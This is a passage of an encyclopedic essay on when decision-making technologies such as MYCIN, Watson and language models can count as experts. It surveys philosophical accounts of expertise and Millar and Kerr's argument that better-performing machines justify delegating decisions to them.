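# Machines as experts: when a decision-making technology may be treated as an expert, and what follows for delegation

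## The question and the background it needs

An expert system, in the narrow sense, is a computer program that applies the rules of human specialists to problems those specialists normally handle, such as diagnosing an infection. In a wider sense, the term covers any technology that makes decisions people would ordinarily leave to an expert, however it works. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers now ask when a technology in this wider sense deserves to count as an expert, and whether that would be a reason to let it decide.

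Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a high fever and falling blood pressure, almost certainly caused by bacteria in the blood. The physician on duty suspects one organism and wants to give the drug that kills it, but the hospital's diagnostic system suggests a different organism and a different drug. The physician has years of training and can examine the patient herself, but the system has been right in such cases more often than the average physician. She has a few minutes to decide. Jason Millar, a philosopher, and Ian Kerr, a legal scholar, build their chapter *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* around cases like this, in which a human expert disagrees with a machine and can't find out in time which of them has the better reasons.

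### How a rule-based expert system works

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, dealt with patients much like this one. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it "the granddaddy of expert systems" in his foreword to a book on the project. The Stanford group preferred to give that title to DENDRAL, its program from the mid-1960s for working out the structure of chemical compounds.

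*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the bacteria in a sample. A very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug based on early clues, such as the organism's shape and how it takes a stain. Many physicians chose badly, and the chapter cites a 1972 study of a community hospital in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the antibiotic treatment of 340 patients and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The MYCIN team wanted a program that could stand in for an infectious disease specialist when none was available.

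The program had two main parts, a knowledge base that held the medical facts and rules and an inference engine that applied them to the patient. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. The knowledge base grew to about 500 such rules.

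The program's rules came from specialists, through a process the field calls knowledge engineering. A specialist stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code. At each meeting, Edward Shortliffe, the medical student whose dissertation was about the program, showed the specialists what followed from the rules they had given him at the previous one, and they corrected the rules. Van Melle reports that putting medical judgement into this form was hard, though some of the experts felt that doing so had made their own decisions more consistent.

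The engine worked backwards from a goal, such as establishing the identity of an organism. It collected every rule whose conclusion bore on identity and checked the conditions of each. If it lacked a value for some condition, such as whether the organism could grow without oxygen, finding that value became a new goal, and the engine looked for rules that would supply it. If no rule did, the program prompted the physician at the terminal for the value. If the physician could not answer, the engine ignored the rule that needed it. Programmers call this backward chaining; a forward-chaining program starts from the data and draws whatever conclusions they allow. In van Melle's sample consultation, about a 55-year-old man with gram-negative rods in his blood, some fifty questions led to four candidate organisms and a single drug, gentamicin, that would cover all four.

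Medical evidence seldom supports a flat "if A, then B". The specialists hedged their rules with words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the project. To express these hedges as numbers, the programmers gave most rules a certainty factor from −1 to 1. A positive factor means that the evidence raises belief in the conclusion, and a negative one means that it lowers it. If the physician is unsure about a condition, the program reduces the rule's effect by multiplying the rule's factor by that of the least certain condition. The *Bacteroides* rule has a factor of 0.6, so if the physician is only 0.7 sure that the organism is a rod, and certain of the other conditions, the rule gives its conclusion a factor of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

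When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the program combines them as

X + Y(1 − X).

Suppose one rule supports *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.6 and another with a factor of 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it, bringing the total to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order doesn't matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9.

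The formula works properly only if the rules bring separate pieces of evidence. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates this with a listener whose belief rises steeply after radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths in the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. If the listener then learns that all three reports came from one source, the belief ought to fall, but the certainty-factor calculation gives the same result either way. Likewise, 0.8 would be too high in the *Bacteroides* example if both rules relied on the same underlying clue.

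MYCIN's builders had noticed a related problem, that many weak rules soon add up to near-certainty. For example, ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each yield about 0.89. The builders kept the scheme because they were satisfied with the program's decisions, which they also tested against those of physicians.

The program looked purely technical, but its rules contained judgements about harm. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that most of the factors attached to those rules mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A physician reading the factor on such a rule could not tell how much of it reflected likelihood and how much reflected the fear of missing a lethal infection.

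MYCIN let its users trace its reasoning. A physician could reply to one of its questions with WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, then type WHY again to see the goal behind that rule, and so on up the chain. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. A specialist who thought a conclusion was wrong could find the rule responsible and rewrite it.

### Systems that learn from examples

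A learned system has no such trail. Its programmers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a body of examples, such as scans with known diagnoses. They do not write down the rules of diagnosis, and in general no single number corresponds to a statement that a specialist could read and dispute.

Watson, the IBM computer that beat the two greatest champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, prompted Millar and Kerr's question. It searched a vast store of text for material relevant to a clue, and learning algorithms adjusted its associations as human experts marked its answers right or wrong. Millar and Kerr point out that its programmers understood the code but could not use it to predict the answers. Watson did show the audience its three leading answers with a confidence level for each, which is a thin explanation. Correcting such a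 system also differs from correcting MYCIN, because a serious error may not come from a faulty line of code. The remedy may be further training, which risks making something else worse.

Today's language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers on almost any subject, go further in the same direction. Their makers can inspect every number in a model but cannot tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Users who ask for reasons will get some, often plausible, but the model generates them by the same process as the answer, and they may not describe the computation that led to it. Research into the models' inner workings recovers only parts of that computation.

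This condition is usually called opacity, and it has more than one cause. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) describes how judges in several American states used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions without fully understanding how the scores were produced, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret. A list of readable rules would be just as opaque to a judge who was not allowed to see it.

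Soon after the quiz, IBM began to adapt Watson to medicine, and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, used it to help match drugs to patients. MYCIN's designers had meant it to advise physicians, but Millar and Kerr asked whether physicians should still make the final decision. They raised the question in *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, which, according to Kerr's note on the paper, they wrote for the first We Robot conference, held in Miami in 2012.

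### Advice, reviewable decisions and relinquishment

To delegate is to give someone or something else the task of deciding, and people can do this to very different degrees.

MYCIN only advised physicians, who had to write a prescription before its recommendation could affect the patient. A system can also decide subject to review. A hospital program might start a change in medication and alert the physician, who can stop it. In a third arrangement, the system decides and no human reviews the decision, or can overrule it, before it takes effect. Automated speeding tickets come close to this in some countries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a camera applies the same measure to everyone, including drivers a police officer might have let off with a warning. The driver may appeal only after the ticket is issued. This last arrangement can be called relinquishment, a word from Millar and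 Kerr's title.

The American Medical Association makes similar distinctions in its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, which physicians use in reporting their services. It divides what it calls autonomous AI into three levels. At Level I, the system offers options, and a physician must act before anything happens. At Level II, the system starts diagnosis or treatment, with an alert and a chance to override. At Level III, the system starts treatment, and a physician who objects must act to contest it. Whether Level III amounts to relinquishment depends on whether anyone can realistically step in before treatment begins. A more recent revision made the definitions more precise but kept the core structure, according to the association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

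The formal grade can be misleading. The physician in the emergency is free to overrule the system, but she has no time to examine its reasons, so her review can amount to little more than choosing whom to believe.

### Experts and professionals

An expert is someone who is far more competent in a field than most people. A professional has that competence, along with duties to the people she serves, a licence that an authority can withdraw, and an obligation to answer for her decisions. A surgeon who gives up her licence when she retires keeps her expertise for a good while, but she is no longer allowed to operate.

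Discussions of expert machines easily conflate competence with membership in a profession. When Millar and Kerr describe what makes a doctor an expert, they list her ability to make appropriate medical decisions alongside her years of training among other doctors and her diploma. The ability is competence, while the training both produces competence and admits her to a profession, and the diploma certifies both. Millar and Kerr's test for machines, roughly a proven record of better results than the average human expert, omits membership in a profession.

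If a patient sues over a doctor's diagnosis, other doctors testify about how the doctor reached it and whether it was sound, and a judge decides whether she met the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law requires of her. A diagnostic system can have an excellent record without owing anyone a duty or being able to lose a licence. So showing that a machine is an expert would not establish that it can fill a professional's place, because someone else would have to take on the professional's duties, or they would lapse.

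### Two readings of one claim

One simple claim is that the more a technology lends itself to being treated as an expert, the more people may delegate decisions to it. The word "may" is ambiguous here. The claim could mean that delegation becomes easier to justify as the case for calling the technology an expert grows stronger, or that people will in fact delegate more. Either could be true without the other. People might delegate decisions to an impressive machine without good justification, and patients and physicians might refuse a system that would have served them better.

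Millar and Kerr make both claims. On justification, they argue that people who have built such machines "will be hard-pressed to find reasons to remain in control" of the decisions at which the machines excel. They also find it easy to imagine a society like theirs delegating more and more important decisions, though they expect people to hold on to control for some time. These are predictions, and a good argument about justification does not establish them.

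Philosophical argument can clarify what expertise requires and whether a machine's better record is enough to justify handing it a decision, including a moral one. Trials that compare machines with human experts supply a premise for such arguments, namely that the machine does better at the task in question. The trials alone give little evidence of what people will do with the result.

Experiments on users are the most direct evidence for the forecast, since they measure when people follow a machine's advice and when they ignore it. They also matter to permission when the case for delegating relies on a human reviewer to catch errors. Records of deployed systems bear on both readings because they show how much control people gave up and what happened as a result. The law also bears on both, since it forbids some kinds of delegation and determines who pays when a machine is wrong, which gives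 hospitals, courts and companies reasons to delegate more or less.

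## Philosophical tests of whether a machine is an expert

The claim that people will struggle to justify withholding control from machines like Watson assumes that such machines can be experts. Millar and Kerr support that assumption by comparing Watson with human specialists.

### From code to expertise

Millar and Kerr conclude that Watson's code *underdetermines* its behaviour, because the programmers could not predict Watson's answers from the code. Someone who knew only the code could not explain how Watson won.

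Human experts have a similar relation to the written rules of their field. Millar and Kerr take this idea from Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists repeat one another's experiments. Collins found that published papers, and even laboratory notes, were usually not enough for a competent scientist to get the same result, and that scientists had to work alongside someone who already knew how to do the experiment. They picked up tacit knowledge this way, which means knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules for doing it.

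Millar and Kerr compare Watson to a scientist, whose tacit knowledge fills the gap between her written rules and her success. They suggest that expert tacit knowledge, "in a weak sense", also fills the gap between Watson's program and its success. Watson acquired this knowledge by having human experts mark its answers, much as an apprentice learns from her seniors' corrections, and Millar and Kerr call this mentoring "of a sort". They accept that Watson can't serve an apprenticeship in conversation with other experts, and they don't credit it with desires or understanding. They mean only that it takes in unstructured information and returns something meaningful, much as a human expert would from the recipient's point of view.

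The parallel between Watson and a scientist with tacit knowledge is loose. A colleague who wants to acquire the scientist's tacit knowledge has to spend time working alongside her. Watson relies instead on a store of numbers and texts, which IBM could copy to a second machine without any mentoring. This store is tacit only in the sense that nobody can restate it as rules for a person to follow.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the best abilities of language models are tacit in this sense. If readable rules could fully describe what a model can do, those rules would amount to an old-style expert system. But expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that rules can't capture the abilities that only the models have. The evidence is not enough to support this conclusion. The old systems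 were weak partly because specialists had to supply the rules a few at a time. MYCIN had only about 500, and the record of such systems shows little about what a billion readable rules could do.

Millar and Kerr base their test for machine expertise on how professors award doctorates. A student receives one when there is strong evidence that she can perform the tasks of her discipline at an expert level. Similarly, a machine is an expert when there is strong evidence that it consistently performs a well-defined set of tasks associated with human expertise, and that on average it gets better results than the average human expert. A machine that keeps beating the best *Jeopardy!* players is an expert at *Jeopardy!*. A self-driving car is an expert driver if its safety record beats the average human driver's by a margin that experts have agreed on in advance.

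This standard is in one way harsher than the one people face, since roughly half of human experts do no better than the average expert and are still considered experts. In other ways it is much easier, because a machine has to handle only one well-defined set of tasks, while a doctoral student has to argue, judge other students' work and identify important problems. The driving example sets an even lower standard, because the average driver is hardly an expert.

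### Whether unpredictability matters

This test doesn't involve code or tacit knowledge. Millar and Kerr use those to argue that Watson is more than a "mere tool". They would call it a sophisticated tool if it ran on a highly predictable program with a narrow range of inputs and outputs, as car-painting robots do. Engineers treat any surprise from those robots as a fault, whereas Watson's designers wanted answers they had not foreseen. Millar and Kerr add that Watson's tasks are complex and distinctively human, and that it played a part in winning the game that its designers did not. Calling it a tool leaves all this out and brings in legal categories that may not fit. They concede that calling robots experts is "by today's standards, a kind of fiction", but they think that calling them tools may become the greater fiction as the machines improve.

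Taken literally, this test makes a pocket calculator an expert at multiplication, which seems wrong. The calculator passes because it multiplies large numbers more reliably than any accountant, and people once earned a living doing such sums by hand. But it only follows a known procedure that guarantees the result, and anyone with paper and patience could do the same. Millar and Kerr can exclude the calculator because it is predictable.

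Unpredictability isn't enough to make a machine an expert, and Millar and Kerr also require good results. A random number generator is about as unpredictable as a device can be, but nobody would call it an expert, and a hospital that used one to pick diagnoses would get terrible results.

Rule-based expert systems are a harder case because the test and the reasoning about tools lead to conflicting conclusions. Suppose a program built like MYCIN chose antibiotics better than the average infectious disease specialist. It would pass the test and so count as an expert. But its rules would account for every recommendation, leaving nothing for tacit knowledge to explain, so by the reasoning about tools it would be only a tool.

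A machine's performance is a better test of whether it is an expert than how it works. If two diagnostic programs give the same answer for every patient, a patient has no reason to think one more expert than the other, even if one learned from examples and the other applies a very long list of readable rules. If only the learned program counted as an expert, it could lose that status as soon as researchers worked out how it operated, even though it would still diagnose just as well. Similarly, nobody thinks a surgeon would stop being an expert if a neuroscientist learned to predict her movements.

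Physicists dealt with similar opacity before learned systems became common. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with noticing the resemblance. Physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials, even though the simulations were in practice inscrutable. The simulations were still useful, but their opacity did not lead anyone to call them experts.

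Unpredictability may still be a rough sign that a system can handle cases nobody prepared it for. The calculator's designers settled in advance how it would treat every possible sum, whereas Watson coped with puns its programmers had never seen. This ability belongs in an account of expertise, but trials can measure it by giving a system unfamiliar cases and counting its successes. Once those results are in, whether the programmers were surprised makes no further difference to whether the system is an expert.

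### Experts who cannot explain, and machines that can

Human experts can usually give reasons for their decisions. If a doctor could never tell patients why she recommended one drug over another, her colleagues would worry. But Millar and Kerr argue that explanations are examples of expertise, not tests of it. In their view, a machine's expertise rests mainly on its success rate. Its explanations give at best some insight into how it works, and they think the same is true of people's explanations.

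*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that a long line of research has described a gap between what human experts can do and what they can accurately explain, especially when they decide by intuition. A radiologist may spot a tumour at a glance and then give a textbook account of tumours that has little to do with how she spotted this one.

But the objection assumed that machines cannot explain themselves, and language models now explain almost anything fluently. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) observes that people have long taken a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding. That sign may be misleading if a system can produce such explanations without the competence that normally goes with them.

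*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compared ChatGPT with language models aligned to the papers on viXra, a preprint server for fringe science. They all answered six questions about gravitational waves, the ripples in space that physicists first detected in 2015, and specialists marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether anyone had detected the waves, ChatGPT gave the accepted history and scored 7 and 6. The fringe answer was that detectors had recorded real signals whose physical nature differed from what general relativity implies, and it scored 2 and 1. The non-physicists among the researchers admitted that they could not have told the difference without the specialists.

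That result favours Millar and Kerr's reply. If a good explanation were the test of expertise, a lay reader would have had to accept the fringe models as experts along with ChatGPT. But the result also shows how much Millar and Kerr's own test depends on human experts, because somebody has to know the right answers before anyone can count a machine's successes.

### Skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that expertise goes beyond rules. Companies were then investing heavily in rule-based programs. According to the Dreyfuses, beginners follow explicit rules, as a learner driver changes gear at a set speed. As people gain experience they rely less on such rules, and once they are experts they immediately see what a situation requires. The Dreyfuses concluded that a specialist who has to state rules for a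 programmer gives the kind that beginners use, and that a program made of those rules will be competent at best.

If they were right, MYCIN could never have become an expert, however many rules its makers added. This claim is partly empirical, so a rule-based program that beat specialists in a fair trial would count against it. The claim also gives no reason to rule out expertise in a system that learns from examples, since nobody has to state rules for it.

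Hubert Dreyfus also objected that computers cannot act intelligently because they have no bodies (Collins and Evans, 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*). This objection covers learned systems too. One of his examples was the chair, which people understand partly because their knees bend and they can sit down.

Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer and a critic of Dreyfus, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks had written about. She was almost totally disabled from birth but, according to Sacks, completely fluent in speech. Collins agreed with Lenat that an individual doesn't need a normal human body to learn what people mean. He imagined that a lion cub with a gift for conversation, if brought up among people, would learn to talk about chairs as they do, "in spite of its funny legs". A community of talking lions would have no concept of a chair, because the bodies of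 most of its members shape how a community lives and talks. Collins still held that computers could not be intelligent, but his reason was that nobody could socialise them.

### Learning to talk like an expert

Collins and Evans built a theory of expertise on this disagreement. They distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins acquired it this way himself, though he was not a physicist and could not have built a detector. He began studying gravitational wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 he was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether tests on a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to justify building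 detectors 4 kilometres long.

Collins and Evans believe that understanding acquired through talk can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They also conjectured, more boldly, that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish her from a full practitioner. They called this the strong interactional hypothesis. They did not really believe it, and tried to find its limit by testing how well blind people could pass as sighted in written conversation. They were surprised to find no limit. They later thought the hypothesis needed some modification to allow for how certain congenital conditions affect early brain development.

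Taken on its own, the hypothesis seems to favour language models. They learn from language without doing any of the work it describes, and they can take part competently in many technical conversations. If a model's answers in a verbal test are indistinguishable from a physicist's, the model would seem to have interactional expertise.

Collins does not accept this, because by "language" he and Evans mean a social practice that includes much tacit knowledge as well as words and grammar. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a survey in which Collins sent physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. A physics professor had written the paper, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists still recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author,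 the style was wrong in ways that were hard to explain, and they thought the type of argument was outdated. Much of this knowledge came from talk among specialists, most of which never reaches print, so a model that learns from written text misses it. Collins and Thorne therefore expect models to be reliable about settled science but not about research in its early stages.

This is a plausible account of one weakness, but it is hard to test. Collins and Thorne discuss a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about three doors and a hidden prize, that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and that models were solving a year or so later. They attribute the change to new online writing about the puzzle or to corrections made by hand, and deny that the models had become better at reasoning. They also devised a new version, which people and models answered very differently, and predicted that models would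 soon solve that one too. They can therefore treat failure as evidence that models lack human understanding and success as evidence that models have absorbed what humans wrote, so no performance on the puzzle could count against their theory.

The argument is also stronger in some fields than in others. Knowing which laboratory's results to believe may well depend on gossip, but a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing anyone in the field. Collins and Thorne themselves accept that machines could contribute to research in sciences such as molecular biology, where specialists agree so fully on procedure that progress comes from solving large numbers of set puzzles.

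Belonging to a community also means being accepted by it. Drawing on Collins and Evans, *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) treats expertise as requiring both personal accomplishment and recognition by others, and denies that an AI system becomes an expert just because it solves problems in a similar way to one. There is also disagreement about whose recognition counts. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that an expert's authority depends partly on the public's appraisal, but *Expert Authority and Objectivity* rejects this view. If the public could confer expert status, popular and fringe chatbots alike might already have it. The physics experiment is a good reason to leave recognition to people who can judge expertise.

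### Knowledge, help and responsibility

*Can AI become an Expert?* (Kim, 2024) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 definition, which says that an intellectual expert has superior knowledge of a domain and can generate new knowledge in answer to questions about it. A machine meets this definition only if it knows something. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something involves believing it, and no trial can settle whether a diagnostic program has beliefs. The ability to generate new knowledge is easier to check, at least if a correct answer to an unfamiliar question counts as new knowledge.

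Goldman later described an expert as someone with the capacity to help laypeople solve problems or carry out tasks that they could not manage alone. Many machines would seem to qualify, including any diagnostic system that helps a nurse identify an infection, but so would a calculator or a good encyclopedia. Goldman was describing people, so anyone who applies his account to machines needs a further reason to attribute that capacity to the device rather than to the people who made it.

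The philosopher Christian Quast starts from the service that experts provide. A society needs people who can handle problems that others can't solve themselves, and it calls those people experts. Experts are also responsible to the people who rely on them. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust, for example, has to use her skill on the patient's behalf and answer for how she uses it. A machine could do the work well and still not be an expert in this sense, because it can't make a commitment to anyone or answer for what it does.

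Kim develops a similar view in more detail. He holds that an expert must have knowledge most people lack, be able to pass it on and develop it, and belong to a community that gives that knowledge authority. From this he derives three conditions (trust, explainability and responsibility) and argues that AI meets none of them.

Kim's argument about trust responds to the philosopher Amber Ross. Ross holds that laypeople rely on experts whose reasoning they don't follow because institutions have vetted those experts, and that there is no special reason to forbid the same reliance on opaque AI. Kim replies that people can at least guess at a human expert's reasons. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child runs after it. A self-driving car may detect only an obstacle and swerve without slowing, and a passenger who assumed that it reasoned like a human driver would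 be badly surprised. Other experts can also examine a colleague's reasoning, as they do in peer review, but they can check only the accuracy of an opaque system.

Accuracy may be enough, however. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it, as long as they have good evidence that it is reliable. Its example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists do have to trust the people who gathered the evidence, but those people need not understand how the program works. Regulators and professional bodies could also build the institutions that Kim finds missing.

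Kim also argues, more briefly, that opaque AI can't be an expert because it can never explain what it knows. Experts ought to explain their knowledge at a level that suits the listener, he says, and "ought" implies "can", so an expert must be able to explain. The premise about duty is reasonable for human experts, but the argument rules out machines only if the duty is part of what makes someone an expert, which Millar and Kerr deny. The claim that opaque AI can never explain is also too strong, because explaining a subject is different from explaining how one reached a verdict about it. A language model can explain logic to a child or a graduate student, often well. It can't reliably describe the computation behind its own answer, but people aren't very good at the equivalent either.

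Kim's case is strongest on responsibility. He takes an example from weather forecasting, where some meteorologists stress the worst case so that people prepare for a hurricane, while others warn that too many false alarms will make people stop listening. Expert advice involves moral judgements of this kind, and experts have to answer for them. MYCIN's rule about burned patients contained such a judgement, but the specialists had made it, and the program could not answer for it. This is a serious objection to giving a machine a professional's standing, but it does not show that the machine is less competent.

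Kim expects critics to cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human and from which professional players now learn. He replies that AlphaGo has know-how, like a violinist or a billiards player, and is not an intellectual expert. It gives the chance of winning after each possible move but no reason why a move is good. His reply concedes a good deal, since violinists and billiards players can certainly be experts. If AlphaGo is an expert of their kind, it is an expert in the weak sense that Millar and Kerr asked for.

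### Understanding, and experts made of two parts

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that even a highly accurate AI system is not an expert. They are responding to scholars who hold that such systems deserve expert status and that people are therefore obliged to rely on their predictions. Their argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the knower. They argue that an expert must stand in a certain relation to understanding and display certain intellectual abilities, and that AI systems do neither. An announcement from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics at the University of Zurich, *New Publication*, reports that they grant AI systems, including language models, at most a weak authority in some contexts.

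Whether a machine can be shown to be an expert depends mainly on what understanding means. If it means being able to say what would happen if the facts were different, and to apply a lesson to new cases, then it can be tested and a machine might pass. If it means an inner grasp that no performance could establish, even a perfect record would not show that a machine has it, but then it is unclear how anyone establishes that a human expert has it.

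Ferrario and his colleagues do allow machines a share in expertise. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread over people and their instruments. When a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. People should then ask whether to trust the pair, not whether to trust the machine.

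This fits a radiologist who has used one system for years and knows which of its findings to doubt. But it fits the physician in the emergency much less well, because she can be paired with the system and still not know whether to follow it or her own judgment when they disagree.

### Expert or authority

The most recent exchange is about the comparison between AI and human experts. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, criticises arguments that people should trust AI the way laypeople trust human experts. She particularly disputes the claim that both are "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust because both are somewhat opaque. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objected to presenting AI systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses", as if they already did what experts do.

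Boisseau is right that the opacity shared by experts and machines proves little, since random number generators and bad doctors are opaque too. People trust experts because of their training, their record and the colleagues who would notice if they went wrong. An argument for trusting a machine needs a comparable basis, and for a well-tested system the most obvious one is its record.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison but argue that it was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than a given person on some question that she has reason to defer to it. Unlike expertise, which is a standing in a field, authority depends on who is asking. A medical student may be an authority for her grandparents but not for anyone at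 her hospital. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, likewise argues that some systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because of their proven reliability and superiority, and separately considers whether their verdicts should replace a person's own reasons.

Even a thermometer has authority in this sense. It can distinguish a temperature of 38 degrees from one of 39 more reliably than any nurse, and she defers to it without wondering whether it understands fever. If the comparison means only that machines can have this kind of authority, the objections about understanding, community and responsibility lose much of their force. But the comparison can then justify only believing a system's diagnosis, and it leaves open whether the system may decide on the treatment.

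Majszak and Sartori also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. One reason to take this seriously, from Žliobaitė (2026) in *AI in Science*, is that instruments that learn make inferences that scientists used to make. This blurs the line between instrument and agent, though she doesn't credit such instruments with agency in any strong sense. Majszak and Sartori's position is better than Millar and Kerr's choice between an expert and a mere tool, because a hospital can own a diagnostic system, calibrate it and switch it off like any other instrument, while its doctors consult it as they would a specialist.

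In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) treats comparisons between AI systems and human informants as scientific models, which can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Comparing a diagnostic system with a specialist works well for finding out how often each is right, but badly for telling a patient who will be held responsible for a mistake. Most of the disagreement over whether machines are experts comes from switching between these two purposes. A machine can have an expert's competence in a well-defined field if its record covers unfamiliar cases and has been checked by people who know the field, but no current machine can take on an expert's responsibilities.

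| Account | What an expert needs | Verdict on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Millar and Kerr | Strong evidence of better average results than the average human expert on a well-defined set of tasks | Yes, in a weak sense; a rule-based system passes the test but looks like a tool |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Skill that no longer depends on rules; for Hubert Dreyfus, intelligence also needs a body | No for rule-based systems; learned systems escape the first objection but not the second |
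| Collins and Evans | Socialisation in a community of experts, through practice or through talk alone | No, although language models imitate the talk |
| Goldman, 2001 | Superior knowledge and the ability to answer new questions | Depends on whether a machine can know anything |
| Goldman, later version | The capacity to help laypeople with problems they can't solve alone | Apparently yes, but calculators and encyclopedias may qualify too |
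| Quast | A role in serving others, with responsibility for how one fills it | No, as long as machines can't answer for what they do |
| Ferrario, Facchini and Termine | Understanding and intellectual abilities | No for the machine alone; possible for a human and machine together |
| Kim | Trust, explainability and responsibility within an expert community | No; AlphaGo has only know-how |
| Boisseau | More than the opacity that experts and machines share | The comparison with experts doesn't justify blind trust in AI |
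| Majszak and Sartori | The comparison concerns authority, so it needs no definition of an expert | AI can be an authority, and may be both instrument and expert |

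## The argument from better results to handing over decisions

If a hospital accepts that a diagnostic system is more competent than its physicians, Millar and Kerr think it will be hard to justify leaving every decision to the physicians. They start from evidence-based practice, now standard in medicine, in which practitioners choose treatments according to the best available research. A pharmacist ought to recommend acetaminophen for a high fever instead of a less effective drug, and if she ignored the evidence, people would have reason to doubt her expertise. They call this pressure the *normative pull of evidence* and believe it applies to a choice between decision-makers as much as to a choice between drugs.

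Their argument has five steps:

1. If the best available evidence suggests that one option is the most likely to produce a good outcome, one ought to choose it.
2. An expert machine, as they define it, has a record of better average results than the average human expert on a well-defined set of tasks.
3. So for those tasks, letting the machine decide is the option most likely to produce a good outcome.
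4. When a human expert and the machine disagree and there is no time to find out why, their records are the only sound basis for choosing between them.
5. So the machine should have the authority to decide, and a human who overrules it and turns out to be right has been lucky.

Millar and Kerr conclude that the machine's verdict should carry authority, rather than being just one more piece of information for a human to consider. They accept that early systems may need a human on hand to catch gross errors.

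### Four cases of agreement and disagreement

Millar and Kerr imagine a human expert and an expert machine working on the same problem, which gives four possible cases. If both recommend the right action, there is nothing to dispute. If both recommend the wrong one, the human is at least as open to blame as the machine, so this case does little to show which of them should decide. That leaves the two cases in which only one of them is right.

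Suppose the machine is right about the patient with the blood infection and the physician is wrong. If she defers to it and the patient recovers, she can cite the machine's record to explain her choice, but if she insists on her own drug and the patient dies, she has no comparable explanation. The family could also ask the hospital why it let her overrule a system with a better record than the average physician.

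Now suppose the physician is right and the machine is wrong. If the hospital follows the machine, the patient suffers, and people may be angrier than they would be about a physician's mistake. Millar and Kerr cite *Moral Machines*, in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggest that people might hold robots to higher standards than human experts. Millar and Kerr reply that the hospital's justification would be just as good as before, because nobody knew which of the two was wrong when the hospital had to choose.

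Millar and Kerr call it moral luck when the physician overrules the machine and saves the patient. The term, from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, covers cases in which people judge someone's conduct partly by things outside her control. A careless driver who hits a child, for example, gets more blame than an equally careless driver on an empty road. Millar and Kerr grant that the physician may have succeeded because her skill really did exceed the machine's, but they deny that her success gives anyone a systematic reason to overrule the machine next time.

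Millar and Kerr concentrate on urgent disagreements because time usually makes the problem easier. A physician with a day to spare can order another test or compare the machine's reasons with her own. They also set aside obvious malfunctions, such as Watson treating Toronto as a US city, because nobody doubts that a human should correct those. They want cases in which each side has a rationale and neither is plainly mistaken. Because machines at the time could not yet defend their conclusions at length, Millar and Kerr approximated such cases with emergencies, in which nobody has time to compare rationales.

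### When a human override helps

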